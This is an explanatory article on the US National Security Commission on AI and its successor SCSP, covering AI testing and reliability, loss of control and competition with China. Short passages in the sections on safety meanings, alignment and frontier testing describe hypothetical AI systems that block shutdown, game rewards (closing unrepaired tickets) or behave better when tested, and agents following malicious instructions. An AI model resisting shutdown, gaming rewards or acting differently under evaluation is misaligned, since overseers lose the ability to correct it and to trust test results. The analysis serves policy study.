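# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Special Competitive Studies Project: AI Safety and Competition with China, 2019 to 2023

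## The two bodies and what they meant by safety

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or "the commission") was a temporary federal body of 15 members that advised the US President and Congress on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade. Days after the commission closed, he founded a private policy organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and much of the commission's staff moved there. Both bodies wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. It is harder to establish how much safety mattered to them and what they meant by it, partly because "AI safety" covers several different worries.

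### A commission created by Congress

US law does not define a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) uses a working definition: Congress establishes the body, it exists for a limited time, its role is to advise or commemorate, members of Congress choose at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. Congress has set up more than 170 commissions since 1989. They give legislators expertise that their own staff lack, and a bipartisan panel can make an awkward proposal easier to accept. Critics say legislators also use commissions to avoid hard decisions and then ignore the reports, which are not binding. A commission's recommendation is therefore evidence of what its members agreed to ask for, but not that anyone acted on it.

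The U.S. Congress set up NSCAI by passing the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Defence authorisation acts are yearly laws that set policy and spending limits for the military. Section 1051 required the commission to study how the United States could "advance the development of artificial intelligence" to serve its security and defence. According to the American Institute of Physics, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, was the key lawmaker behind the provision.

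NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report summarises the subjects that Congress listed, in this order: national competitiveness, the means of keeping a technological advantage, international trends, research investment, the workforce, the potential risks of military use, ethical concerns, data standards and the future evolution of AI. The word "safety" does not appear in that summary; the closest subjects are risks and ethics, sixth and seventh on the list. Commissioners who wrote mostly about competition were following their statutory mandate.

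Congress had also put the commission under two open-government laws, though it took a lawsuit to settle that they applied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued in 2019, complaining that the commission met in private and published no agendas or minutes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia first held that the commission must answer freedom-of-information requests, then ruled in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) that it must also open its meetings and publish its papers. By March 2021 the commission had held five public sessions and released more than 2,500 pages. It presented this openness as one of its two guiding principles and did not mention the lawsuit.

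### The commissioners and their employers

Leaders of congressional committees from both parties chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and two cabinet secretaries chose the other three. The table combines NSCAI's record of who nominated each commissioner with the career details in its *Commissioner Bios*.

| Commissioner | Post at the time, or main background | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures; former chief executive of Google | Mac Thornberry, House Armed Services |
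| Robert Work (vice chair) | Consultant; former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed, Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes, House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | AI scientist, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff, House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies; former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone, House Energy and Commerce |
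| Christopher Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies | Mark Warner, Senate Intelligence |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune, Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Adam Smith, House Armed Services |
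| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden, House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist; first chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Wilbur Ross, Secretary of Commerce |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |
| Jason Matheny | Director of a Georgetown University centre on security and technology; former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Richard Burr, Senate Intelligence |
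| Katharina McFarland | National Academies board chair; former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition | Jim Inhofe, Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense |

Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore worked for four companies that sell cloud computing, which larger federal AI programmes would need. When Defense One (2021) raised the appearance of bias, Horvitz answered that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on one subject, the recommendations about government's relations with the private sector. Among the other commissioners, McFarland sat on the board of the defence contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile division, and Schmidt held private investments in AI start-ups. No commissioner's main employer was a civil-liberties group or an institute devoted to AI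 safety.

### Staff, reports and dates

Ylli Bajraktari ran the staff as executive director. NSCAI's *Staff List* has 44 names, excluding interns and outside contributors, with 29 of them in research and analysis. By November 2019 the commission had received more than 200 briefings, some classified. The final report came with draft statutes and executive orders to give Congress or the President text to start from.

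The commission began work in March 2019. It published a short initial report in July and its first substantial one, NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), in November. The commissioners then decided to give advice as they went rather than wait until the end. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March, soon after the President's budget request, while Congress was still writing the next year's spending and defence bills. The commission put that report's recommendations on foreign threats in a classified annex for the government, so the public record of its threat analysis is incomplete. A second set of recommendations from NSCAI (2020) followed in July, and another interim report followed in October.

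Under the original statute, the commission would have closed that same month, but Congress had given it another year. It published a draft of its final report in January 2021. Datanami (2021) reported that the commissioners unanimously approved the finished text on 1 March 2021 and sent it to Congress and the President. Unanimity helped the report politically, but it also means that the text is limited to what all 15 commissioners could accept and leaves out anything that individual members would have put more strongly.

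The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt announced SCSP four days later, with Bajraktari as its head. SCSP's model was the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, a private study of national policy that the Rockefeller family's foundation funded and Henry Kissinger directed. Like that project, SCSP divided its work among panels. Its six panels covered foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. Its money came through a Schmidt family foundation. No statute required SCSP to consider ethics or the risks of military use, and its stated mission was to strengthen America's "long-term competitiveness". The open-government laws that bound the commission do not apply to a private foundation, so most of the evidence about SCSP is what it chose to publish and what its people said in public.

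### The seven principles of 2019

The interim report is the earliest full statement of how the commissioners thought safety and competition fitted together. They set out seven principles on which they hoped to build a national consensus:

1. Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
2. Adopting AI for defence and security is an urgent national imperative.
3. Business leaders and officials must share responsibility for the welfare and security of Americans.
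4. People remain essential, so the country must train AI talent at home and attract it from abroad.
5. Measures to protect American technology must preserve free inquiry.
6. Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
7. American uses of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

The commissioners discussed safety mainly under the sixth principle, where they wrote that national security officials and many people who work on AI ethics both want safe, robust and reliable systems that are tested before use, with humans responsible for the results. They worried that debate would "paralyze AI development", and concluded that there was an ethical imperative to field safe, reliable and secure systems faster. They made a related argument under the first principle, that a country in the lead is best placed to secure the technology and to shape international norms for its use.

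On this view the two aims support each other, which is reasonable because soldiers will not trust a weapon that misfires. But the principles include no rule for cases where making a system safe takes longer than a rival is willing to wait.

### Three meanings of safety

How often that case arises depends on which kind of safety is at stake.

**Reliability** means that a system does what its designers built it to do, including under attack and in conditions it did not meet in training. For example, a drone's vision software trained on footage of desert roads might mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle in snow, without anyone intending harm. NSCAI discussed this danger at some length in 2019, warning that AI is brittle outside stable test environments, that attackers can corrupt its data or trick it, and that some countries may field systems that aren't ready.

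**Misuse** is using a working system to do harm. A criminal who clones someone's voice to demand a ransom from their family needs the software to work well. Most of the threats in the interim report are of this kind: faked video in election campaigns, faster cyber attacks, mass surveillance, and terrorists with tools that only states used to have.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system pursues ends its makers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. For example, a system ordered to keep a computer network running might learn to block its operators' attempts to shut it down, because a shutdown would interrupt the network. The interim report has no heading for this. It divides the threats from AI into what an adversary could do with it and what a system could do "if employed without safeguards", and it explains the second mostly through accidents and over-reliance. It also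 mentions that interactions among several AI systems might end in catastrophe, which is close to loss of control. The report sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, for the near term in favour of "narrow" systems built for particular jobs.

That choice was defensible in 2019. The commissioners noted that machines were still far behind people at common-sense reasoning and at applying what they learned in one task to another, and that experts disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive. But the choice left the commission with little to say about a danger that became a public controversy once capable general-purpose models reached the market.

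Competitiveness means the economic, technical and military standing of the United States relative to its rivals, chiefly China, so an American advance that China matches at once does not increase it. Each kind of safety affects it differently. Reliability mostly helps, though it takes time and money, so a body could take reliability very seriously without ever facing a hard choice between safety and competitiveness. Defences against misuse often need better AI, which is a further reason to build it, although limits on who may obtain a powerful model can reduce its maker's sales. Safety and competitiveness are most likely to conflict over loss of control, because the proposed remedies include slowing the most advanced work, and a country that slows alone may fall behind.

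### Four measures of weight

Since almost every official document endorses safety, the endorsement itself carries little information. Four other things carry more, and different records bear on each.

One measure of NSCAI's attention to safety is the space it gave the subject. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters in two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". One chapter, the seventh, deals chiefly with whether AI systems work as intended, and the fourth includes the risks of autonomous weapons. In the draft that NSCAI published in January 2021, the seventh chapter ran to about four pages and the one on keeping technology out of rivals' hands to about nine. Page counts can mislead, though, because the seventh chapter also has its own action plan and an appendix covers responsible development.

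The order of priorities is clearest in short texts. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the final report, names leadership, talent, hardware and investment in innovation as the areas where the stakes of the competition made action necessary. Testing is not on the list, although the letter elsewhere calls for responsible use and for standards that protect privacy.

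The third measure is money, as recorded in the funding table at the back of the final report and in the budgets and defence acts that followed. Funding is harder to exaggerate than descriptions of priorities, but it gives more weight to whatever is expensive. A small funding request for testing is therefore weak evidence of indifference to it. A chip factory costs billions, while a rule that no system may enter service untested costs the Treasury very little and can still delay a weapon for a year.

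The fourth measure is which aim gives way when the two conflict. It is the most telling measure and the hardest to apply, because authors can avoid writing about the conflict. In their 2019 letter, Schmidt and Work listed the country's hard choices as economic against security interests, openness against protection, and commercial against national objectives. They did not list safety against speed, though the body of the same report records that dispute. Defence experts wanted weapons fielded sooner, while technologists and ethicists wanted the military to slow down or abstain for fear of a catastrophic accident. The commissioners put off a judgment on lethal autonomous weapons until they had heard more from both sides. Evidence of what they and their successors did when they had to choose must come from later documents: the final report's position on those weapons, and the 2023 policy memos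 and public statements on whether and how to regulate the most capable AI models.

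## What the final report says about testing and reliability

The commission covered reliability mainly in chapter 7 of its final report. It assumed that any AI system will sometimes fail, and asked that the people who field one have good reasons to rely on it and know when those reasons no longer apply.

### Justified confidence

The chapter's title, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems", uses a phrase from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international engineering standard for systems and software. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence", according to a footnote in NSCAI's published summary of the chapter, which has the same title. People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

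People's confidence in a system may not match the evidence that it works. A crew might trust a new sensor because the salesman impressed them, or switch off one that has been well tested. No single standard of evidence suits every system, since software that picks out targets needs more evidence behind it than software that sorts supply requests.

For ordinary software, engineers can draw much of that evidence from the design, because someone wrote each rule and can explain it. Developers of machine-learning systems work more by experiment: they train a model on examples, measure what it does and adjust it. A footnote to NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory essay in the final report, lists the drawbacks. The models are often too complex to interpret, and they learn narrow tasks, so what they learn may not carry over to field conditions that differ from the training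 data. Because inspecting the design reveals so little, the case for relying on such a system rests mostly on tests.

### Why one acceptance test is not enough

Before paying for conventional equipment, a buyer can run an acceptance test to check that it meets its specification. For a learned system, the test result may hold only under conditions like those of the test.

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a detector searches aerial images for missile launchers. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. In the acceptance test, held in clear weather, it detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other vehicles. In snow, the detection rate falls to 70% and the false alarm rate rises to 15%.

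| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alerts, out of 9,900 other vehicles | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 16% | 4.5% |

The software is the same in both columns. Even in clear weather, only about one alert in six is correct, because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1 and a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than true ones. If *p* is the share of launchers among the vehicles, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). All three quantities can change after the test. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, and the detector kept its clear-weather detection rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 5%, only one alert in 54 would be correct.

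An engineer could make the detector more sensitive in snow so that it finds some of the launchers it missed, but it would then raise even more false alerts. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of such a threshold as a value judgment. It gives the example of medical diagnosis, where missing an illness delays treatment and a false diagnosis leads to costly and dangerous treatment. With the detector, a missed launcher may fire on friendly troops, and a false alert may lead to a strike on a bus. A single accuracy figure does not show how someone chose between those errors.

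Horvitz and colleagues also describe chains of AI systems, in which one program tracks and classifies objects, a second uses that output to rank targets, and a third uses the ranking to match weapons to targets. The chain can fail even when each program passes its own test. Improving one program can also make the chain perform worse, because the others depended on its old behaviour.

### Five faults and their remedies

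The commissioners divided the problem into five areas, the first of which is robustness. NSCAI described current systems as often brittle at the limits of their competence, which are hard to locate in advance, and as open to attack and bias. The commissioners wanted more federal research on security, robustness and ways to interpret what a model is doing. They also wanted agencies to design the surrounding system so that a failure does less damage, with components that check their inputs and monitors that respond to anomalies. For example, a system that detects launchers might pass snowy images to a human analyst, which is easier than building a detector that works in all weather. But this protection depends on a monitor that recognises unfamiliar conditions, and the commissioners warned that monitoring can itself give spies and saboteurs a way into the system.

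The second area is how people and machines work together. People trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and nobody had good measures of how a combined team performs. NSCAI recommended a sustained research programme in the national security laboratories, clearer policies on human roles, and continuing training. The technical guidance from Horvitz and colleagues explains that a human in the loop is a weak safeguard by itself, because operators get used to confirming the machine's results without scrutiny and may freeze when they unexpectedly have to take control. It therefore tells agencies to test the human and the machine as a team, and to build displays that warn when conditions differ greatly from those in the machine's training.

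The third area is testing itself, known in defence as TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its use. A launcher detector specified for clear weather could pass verification but fail validation if it is needed in a northern winter. NSCAI found that traditional TEVV could not provide the necessary assurance and that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness. It called for "an entirely new type of TEVV" and more research funding to support it. It recommended that the Department of Defense test continuously, make testing tools more widely available and improve its ranges, including simulated ones. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, provide and regularly update standards, metrics and tools.

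NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, recommended that the Pentagon adopt "a sweeping package" of testing processes and resources. The final version used the seemingly weaker phrase "tailor and develop" for what the department should do with its policies, but it kept the draft's specific requests and added one, to restructure how the department sets requirements for design and testing.

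The fourth fault was a lack of staff assigned to responsible AI. Only the Department of Defense had a dedicated lead for it. Elsewhere in the national security agencies, employees usually did the work voluntarily and part-time. NSCAI wanted a full-time senior official in every department or agency critical to national security and in every branch of the armed services. It also wanted a standing group of experts in the National AI Initiative Office to advise them. The officials would run training, advise on policy, coordinate with other agencies and shape procurement. Their listed duties do not include the power to stop a system from entering service.

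Accountability, the fifth area, concerns what happens once a system is in use. Agencies and their overseers told the commission that they could not see well enough into their own systems, and vendors wanted to know what they had to make auditable. NSCAI proposed extending existing accountability policies over a system's whole life and protecting channels for individuals to report irresponsible development. It also asked for audits, a review mechanism for the most sensitive or risky systems, and appeals and grievance processes for people affected by AI systems. These are the strongest controls in the chapter but also the least specified, since the commissioners did not decide who would conduct the review or whether it could block a deployment.

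### The technical guidance behind the chapter

The Key Considerations, a guide for agencies, contains the detail and went through several editions. The commission issued the first with its July 2020 recommendations, and NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* includes an abridged version as an appendix to the final report. One commissioner, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, wrote the 2021 edition with three co-authors. He led the commission's group on ethics and responsible AI, whose other members were Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths.

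The guide covers democratic values, engineering, system performance, human-AI interaction and accountability. Much of it would directly help the owner of the launcher detector. The guide recommends that developers record where their data came from and which tests they ran, and say when a new setting requires retesting or retraining. It also recommends red teaming, in which teams try to break the system before an enemy does. After deployment, operators should keep checking that performance stays within acceptable limits. High-consequence systems should switch to a safe, reduced mode when they fail.

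NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) asked the heads of national security agencies to apply these practices to the systems they buy as well as those they build. Agencies could still write policies to suit their own needs. That flexibility is sensible, since a translation tool and a missile interceptor need different tests, but it makes compliance hard to judge from outside. According to NSCAI, by January 2021 groups in the Pentagon's AI centre had compared their practices with the guide, and the Department of Homeland Security's AI strategy had reinforced some of the guide's recommendations.

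The guide addresses the conflict between safety and speed more frankly than the commission's seven principles of 2019, though its example is much smaller in scale. Horvitz and colleagues discuss an autonomous vehicle whose designers must assign weights to fast travel and safe travel. More weight on speed may mean less on safety, and some person or organisation has to "make a call about the trade". They advise engineers to make that decision deliberately and record it. A national programme to field AI quickly involves the same kind of decision, but the principles contained no equivalent instruction for the people running one.

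### Reliability as a means to adoption

NSCAI justified this work by warning that AI would lose support if systems routinely failed to work as designed or were unpredictable in ways that could do serious harm. Officials would decline to adopt them, operators would leave them unused, Congress would withhold funding and the public would not back them.

The same reasoning appears in the report's introduction. In the January version, NSCAI wrote that hurrying would be "counterproductive and dangerous" if it made Americans lose confidence in AI's benefits, but that delay would leave the next generation with outdated tools against a modern adversary. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concludes that the United States "must act now to field AI systems". FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* identified fast fielding as the report's one message "above all".

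This is an incomplete argument for safety, because people lose trust in a system only when they notice its failures. An analyst who sees only the launcher detector's alerts will never learn about the 30 launchers it missed in the snow, and may go on trusting it. If adoption were the only goal, nobody would have a reason to fix that fault. An agency could also win over reluctant operators with publicity instead of better engineering.

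But several recommendations are hard to explain if the commissioners simply wanted people to use more AI. They treated excessive trust in AI as a fault. In a 2020 document, NSCAI conceded that keeping the records needed for audits would raise the cost of building systems, but called the expense "a necessary investment". It gave the example of a soldier whose AI-enabled weapon violates the laws of war, and said a tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened. The same document proposed an ombudsman to take reports of irresponsible use, and grievance processes for the people affected.

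Chapter 8, on privacy and civil liberties, contains even firmer measures. In its January draft, NSCAI acknowledged that every system makes errors and asked for redress when an error leads to a refused visa, a place on a no-fly list or an arrest. Each intelligence agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI would have an office to review relevant systems before use. Independent centres would test systems that could affect US persons, and testing would be mandatory for high-stakes systems. People wrongly kept off an aircraft have no influence over whether the government adopts AI, so the commissioners evidently thought such people deserved protection for their own sake.

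Those claims depend on who the person is, however. Chapter 7 has no matching requirement for independent testing of military systems, although the commissioners dealt separately with the testing of autonomous weapons. If the launcher detector mistook a bus abroad for a target, the driver would have less protection under these proposals than an American traveller. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* thought the safeguards needed higher priority in any case, and urged the government not to wait until dangerous systems were entrenched.

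The draft also contains a rare passage on which aim should give way when they conflict. NSCAI wrote that in combat it may sometimes be reasonable to use a system that offers an immediate advantage while knowing that it might fail. In other cases, a commander might want the highest assurance before putting lives at risk. The ISO standard points towards requiring stronger evidence the more people depend on a system. Soldiers in combat depend heavily on their equipment, yet the commissioners were willing to accept weaker evidence there. They had a fair reason, because people also die when the system is not used. For example, a detector that misses 30 launchers is better than a search that misses 60. But the commissioners did not set a threshold for how much confidence is enough. They left that to the people using the system, who would often be under pressure to act.

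### General AI, alignment and loss of control

Chapter 7 is about systems that do a defined job badly. The terms "artificial general intelligence", "alignment" and "loss of control" do not appear in the chapter's January draft or its published summary. None of the report's 16 chapters is about AGI.

The commissioners discussed artificial general intelligence in the introductory essay on AI. The January version has one paragraph on it, which uses that term once and attributes it to "some researchers". The commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They added that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the United States should not shy away from working towards systems with more human-like abilities. The paragraph does not make this work conditional on keeping such systems under control. The essay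 in the final report has the same heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence".

The commission's own evidence did not support a claim as strong as "decades away." In 2019 the commissioners had reported that experts disagreed widely about the date. The 2021 essay itself warns that forecasting AI is difficult and that few people five years earlier would have predicted the recent advances in language. Those advances led to ChatGPT less than two years after the draft appeared.

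The technical guide opens with a section on "aligning" systems with American values, by which NSCAI mostly meant privacy, fairness, due process and the laws of war. But the word also covered the goals that engineers write into a system. One failure the guide mentions is reward hacking, in which a system earns its stated reward in a way that defeats the purpose behind it. A maintenance scheduler rewarded for each closed repair ticket might close tickets on aircraft that nobody has repaired. The guide compares badly specified goals to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

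That story is about loss of control, and Horvitz and colleagues knew the research on the subject when they wrote the guide. Their footnotes cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They also cite a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, with "Managing Loss of Control" in its subtitle, though as a source of sample questions for risk assessments. The commission's experts therefore knew the main ideas, but treated the problems as engineering faults in limited systems. Their remedies, which were to specify goals more carefully, rule out forbidden outcomes and watch for odd behaviour, all assume that the system is not working against the people who apply them.

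### How tests of frontier models differ

Developers and outside evaluators now run a different kind of test on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. TEVV starts from a specification and an intended use. A general-purpose model has no complete specification because its users keep finding new uses for it, so testers examine what it could do as well as whether it does its job. They test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or resists correction.

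The two kinds of test can give opposite results. Higher accuracy makes the launcher detector better. But a model that gives accurate, dependable answers about making a pathogen is more dangerous than one that makes mistakes, even though it would score better on a reliability test. A TEVV programme for a chatbot that drafts supply orders could miss this danger, because nobody specified pathogens as part of the chatbot's work.

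Loss of control is also harder to test for. A detector performs the same whether or not it is being tested, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. If it does, good results give little reason for confidence, however many tests the developer runs.

Still, several practices in the commission's guide are part of current work on frontier models, including red teaming, retesting after each change and monitoring in use. The guide's concern with unexpected interactions between AI systems also applies to teams of AI agents. Recent proposals for outside audits of frontier developers use the phrase "justified confidence". The auditors would examine confidential information and check the companies' claims about safety and security. In 2020 NSCAI noted the lack of any external oversight mechanism specific to AI in national security, and left open how to fill the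 gap.

### Defence testing since 2021

The commission's term "justified confidence" spread quickly among people working in defence. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) records a three-day workshop on the subject that an Army research board held in September 2022. In MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI*, a speaker called justified confidence "the critical issue" in getting AI into wide use, again treating adoption as the goal.

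In 2023, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published a fuller assessment. The Air Force had asked for a study of how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The committee found that the Air Force had brought in few AI capabilities and was adopting them slowly, but the committee expected the pace to increase. It observed that companies had developed test methods alongside products such as autonomous vehicles and chatbots, but that the Pentagon could not simply copy those methods because military systems were more complex and had graver consequences. The committee also discussed trust and justified confidence as ways of gaining "end-user buy-in", much as the commissioners had.

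Since the commission's final report, the Pentagon has put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. In January 2026 he set a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models within the department within 30 days of their public release. Rapid updates are compatible with the continuous testing that the commission recommended if the tests are largely automatic and there are enough staff to interpret the results. Shrinking the independent office makes it harder to provide those staff.

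The measurement problem also remains unsolved. In a March 2026 policy report, New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, called for metrics to evaluate models that must act autonomously as circumstances change, and for a decision on whether the government needs formal "autonomy readiness levels". It also proposed a research institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, at a cost of $80 million to $100 million over five years. The request for metrics closely resembles the one that the commission made to NIST in 2021, though it does not prove that the Pentagon has no such metrics.

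## What the final report says about China and autonomous weapons

The commissioners wanted the government to field AI quickly mainly because of China. Their case for competing with China is in the second half of the final report, but the first half relies on it. That case is most directly relevant to safety in chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, because a rule that makes a weapon safer may also make it slower than a rival's.

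### The argument about China

The commissioners did not set out the argument step by step, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives broad economic, military and political power to the countries that lead in it.
2. China has the means and the will to lead.
3. The US government is not ready to compete, or to defend the country against AI-enabled threats.
4. It must therefore organise for the competition, spend much more and protect the advantages the country still has.

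NSCAI supported the first premise more with reasoning than with data. Its *Final Report* argued that a machine able to perceive and act faster and more accurately than a person is an advantage in any field, civilian or military. The commission expected drone swarms, missiles and cyber attacks to come too fast for human defenders, who would need AI of their own. Its January 2021 draft also argued that an online platform with more users gathers more data, which improves its algorithms, and the better service attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate the market. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could collect data on their users abroad and put pressure on countries that depended on them.

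In the same draft, however, the commissioners described many AI tools as cheap, publicly available and quick to spread. A country gains little lasting power from having a technology first if everyone else soon has it too. Schmidt and Work partly addressed this problem by distinguishing ordinary tools from the most advanced research, which needed so much computing power and data that they feared only a few big companies and powerful states could afford it.

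Most of the statistics concern the second premise. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with goals tied to dates. It supports "national champion" firms such as Huawei, Baidu and Tencent, and the commissioners said it also acquired foreign know-how through espionage, recruitment and investment. The number of science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates from Chinese universities grew by 360% between 2000 and 2014, compared with 54% in the United States. Judging by papers accepted at one leading conference in 2019, Chinese researchers made up about 29% of the top group in deep learning, the branch of AI behind most recent advances. These figures are good evidence of China's scale but weaker evidence of where the next breakthrough would happen, since the commissioners also noted that talent moved between the two countries, particularly from China to the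 United States.

The commissioners cited the fall in federal research spending, from a peak above 2% of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018, as evidence that the US government was unprepared. The government had also tightened visas for skilled workers. Several White House offices shared responsibility for technology policy, and none could settle disputes among the others. The country no longer made the most advanced chips, and Schmidt and Work warned that most of the world's supply came from a single plant 110 miles across the water from China.

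The conclusion depends on two further premises: that a Chinese lead would harm Americans, and that government action can change the outcome. On the first, the commissioners wrote that China's progress concerned them as a security matter only because its government was authoritarian and threatened American interests. They cited that government's use of AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. On the second, they relied on precedents such as the interstate highways and the education act that followed the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Those programmes show that the federal government can build infrastructure and support education on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that it can keep the country ahead of a rival that is also advancing.

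### The forecast

The commissioners expressed varying degrees of confidence in their forecast that China could overtake the United States in AI. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the published summary of chapter 9, gives the most exact version. It says that most indexes put the United States ahead but the gap was closing quickly, and that China "stands a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States" as the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. In the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that China had the might, talent and ambition to take the lead within a decade "if current trends do not change". Schmidt and Work wrote only that they took China's ambition seriously. They also called China a peer "in many areas" of AI, where the draft's introduction had said "some". Defense One reported a separate warning from Work that the US armed forces could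 lose their technical advantage within ten years unless they adopted AI faster.

None of these versions gives a probability or defines what it means to lead. The sources were also not all independent. In the draft, the footnote to the chapter 9 forecast cites a CNBC news story, an article about a projection by the Allen Institute for AI, and an essay that Schmidt wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison. The draft cites only that essay for the claim that China was already a peer in some areas. The Allen Institute projected that China would overtake the United States in its share of the most-cited AI papers by 2025. This is more specific than the commission's forecast, but a country can lead in papers without having the best products.

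ITIF, a Washington think tank, later went further in *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), calling it "only a matter of time" before China matched or surpassed American capabilities. But Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) found that China was strong in some hardware fields and still behind in foundational ones, especially those that foreign export controls targeted.

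As of December 2026, more than halfway through the decade the commission considered, China's most capable public AI models are close to those of the United States but have not overtaken them. This comparison excludes companies' unreleased models.

Some Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice known as distillation. This can keep the gap narrow, but it can't by itself put those companies ahead, which matters for the forecast.

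The commission's forecast could still come true by 2031, but it will be hard to judge even then, because the trends it depended on have changed. If China is still behind, the commissioners can say that the United States heeded their warning. The size of the gap is also a poor measure of danger. *Red Lines*, an assessment of seven leading Chinese developers, argues for looking at what their systems can do as well as how far behind they are. It finds that the systems can already contribute to cyber attacks, and that agents built on models from China's DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

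### Whether invention is the right measure

Some scholars dispute the forecast's focus on innovation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work the commissioners cited as evidence of the American lead, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. On this view, a country that uses a year-old model well in its factories and hospitals may gain more than one that has the best current model but rarely uses it.

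The commissioners' draft partly answered Ding's objection. It said that many of AI's most important effects would come from using existing algorithms, some more than ten years old, and that engineering would matter as much as science. The commissioners also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Ding's objection therefore weakens their forecast more than their programme, since papers, star researchers and model rankings are poor measures of AI use. SCSP later called the spread of technology "the key driver of long-term productivity growth". A country that competes through wide use also has a stronger commercial reason to make systems reliable, although it exposes more people to their failures.

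### Organising, training, building and protecting

The commission's first proposed measure was a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The vice president would chair it, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day. It would bring together the officials responsible for security, the economy and science, settle disputes among them and write a national technology strategy.

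That strategy would have to weigh "difficult tradeoffs", and the chapter 9 summary lists nine questions that the competition raises. They include how to compete without giving up individual liberty, how to balance defence against the economy, and how to keep research open while preventing theft. None of them is about how long to test a system when a rival may field one sooner, or what to do if the most advanced research becomes dangerous in itself.

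The commissioners proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the 1958 law, to pay for training in mathematics, computing and related subjects. They also called immigration a "national security imperative". In 2013 the United States had 15 times as many immigrant inventors as it had inventors living abroad, and the commissioners thought rivals would find this advantage hard to copy. Some immigrants might carry technology home, but the commissioners considered broad restrictions too blunt, partly because companies would move their laboratories to wherever the researchers were. They preferred closer vetting of visa applicants as a way to limit problematic research collaborations.

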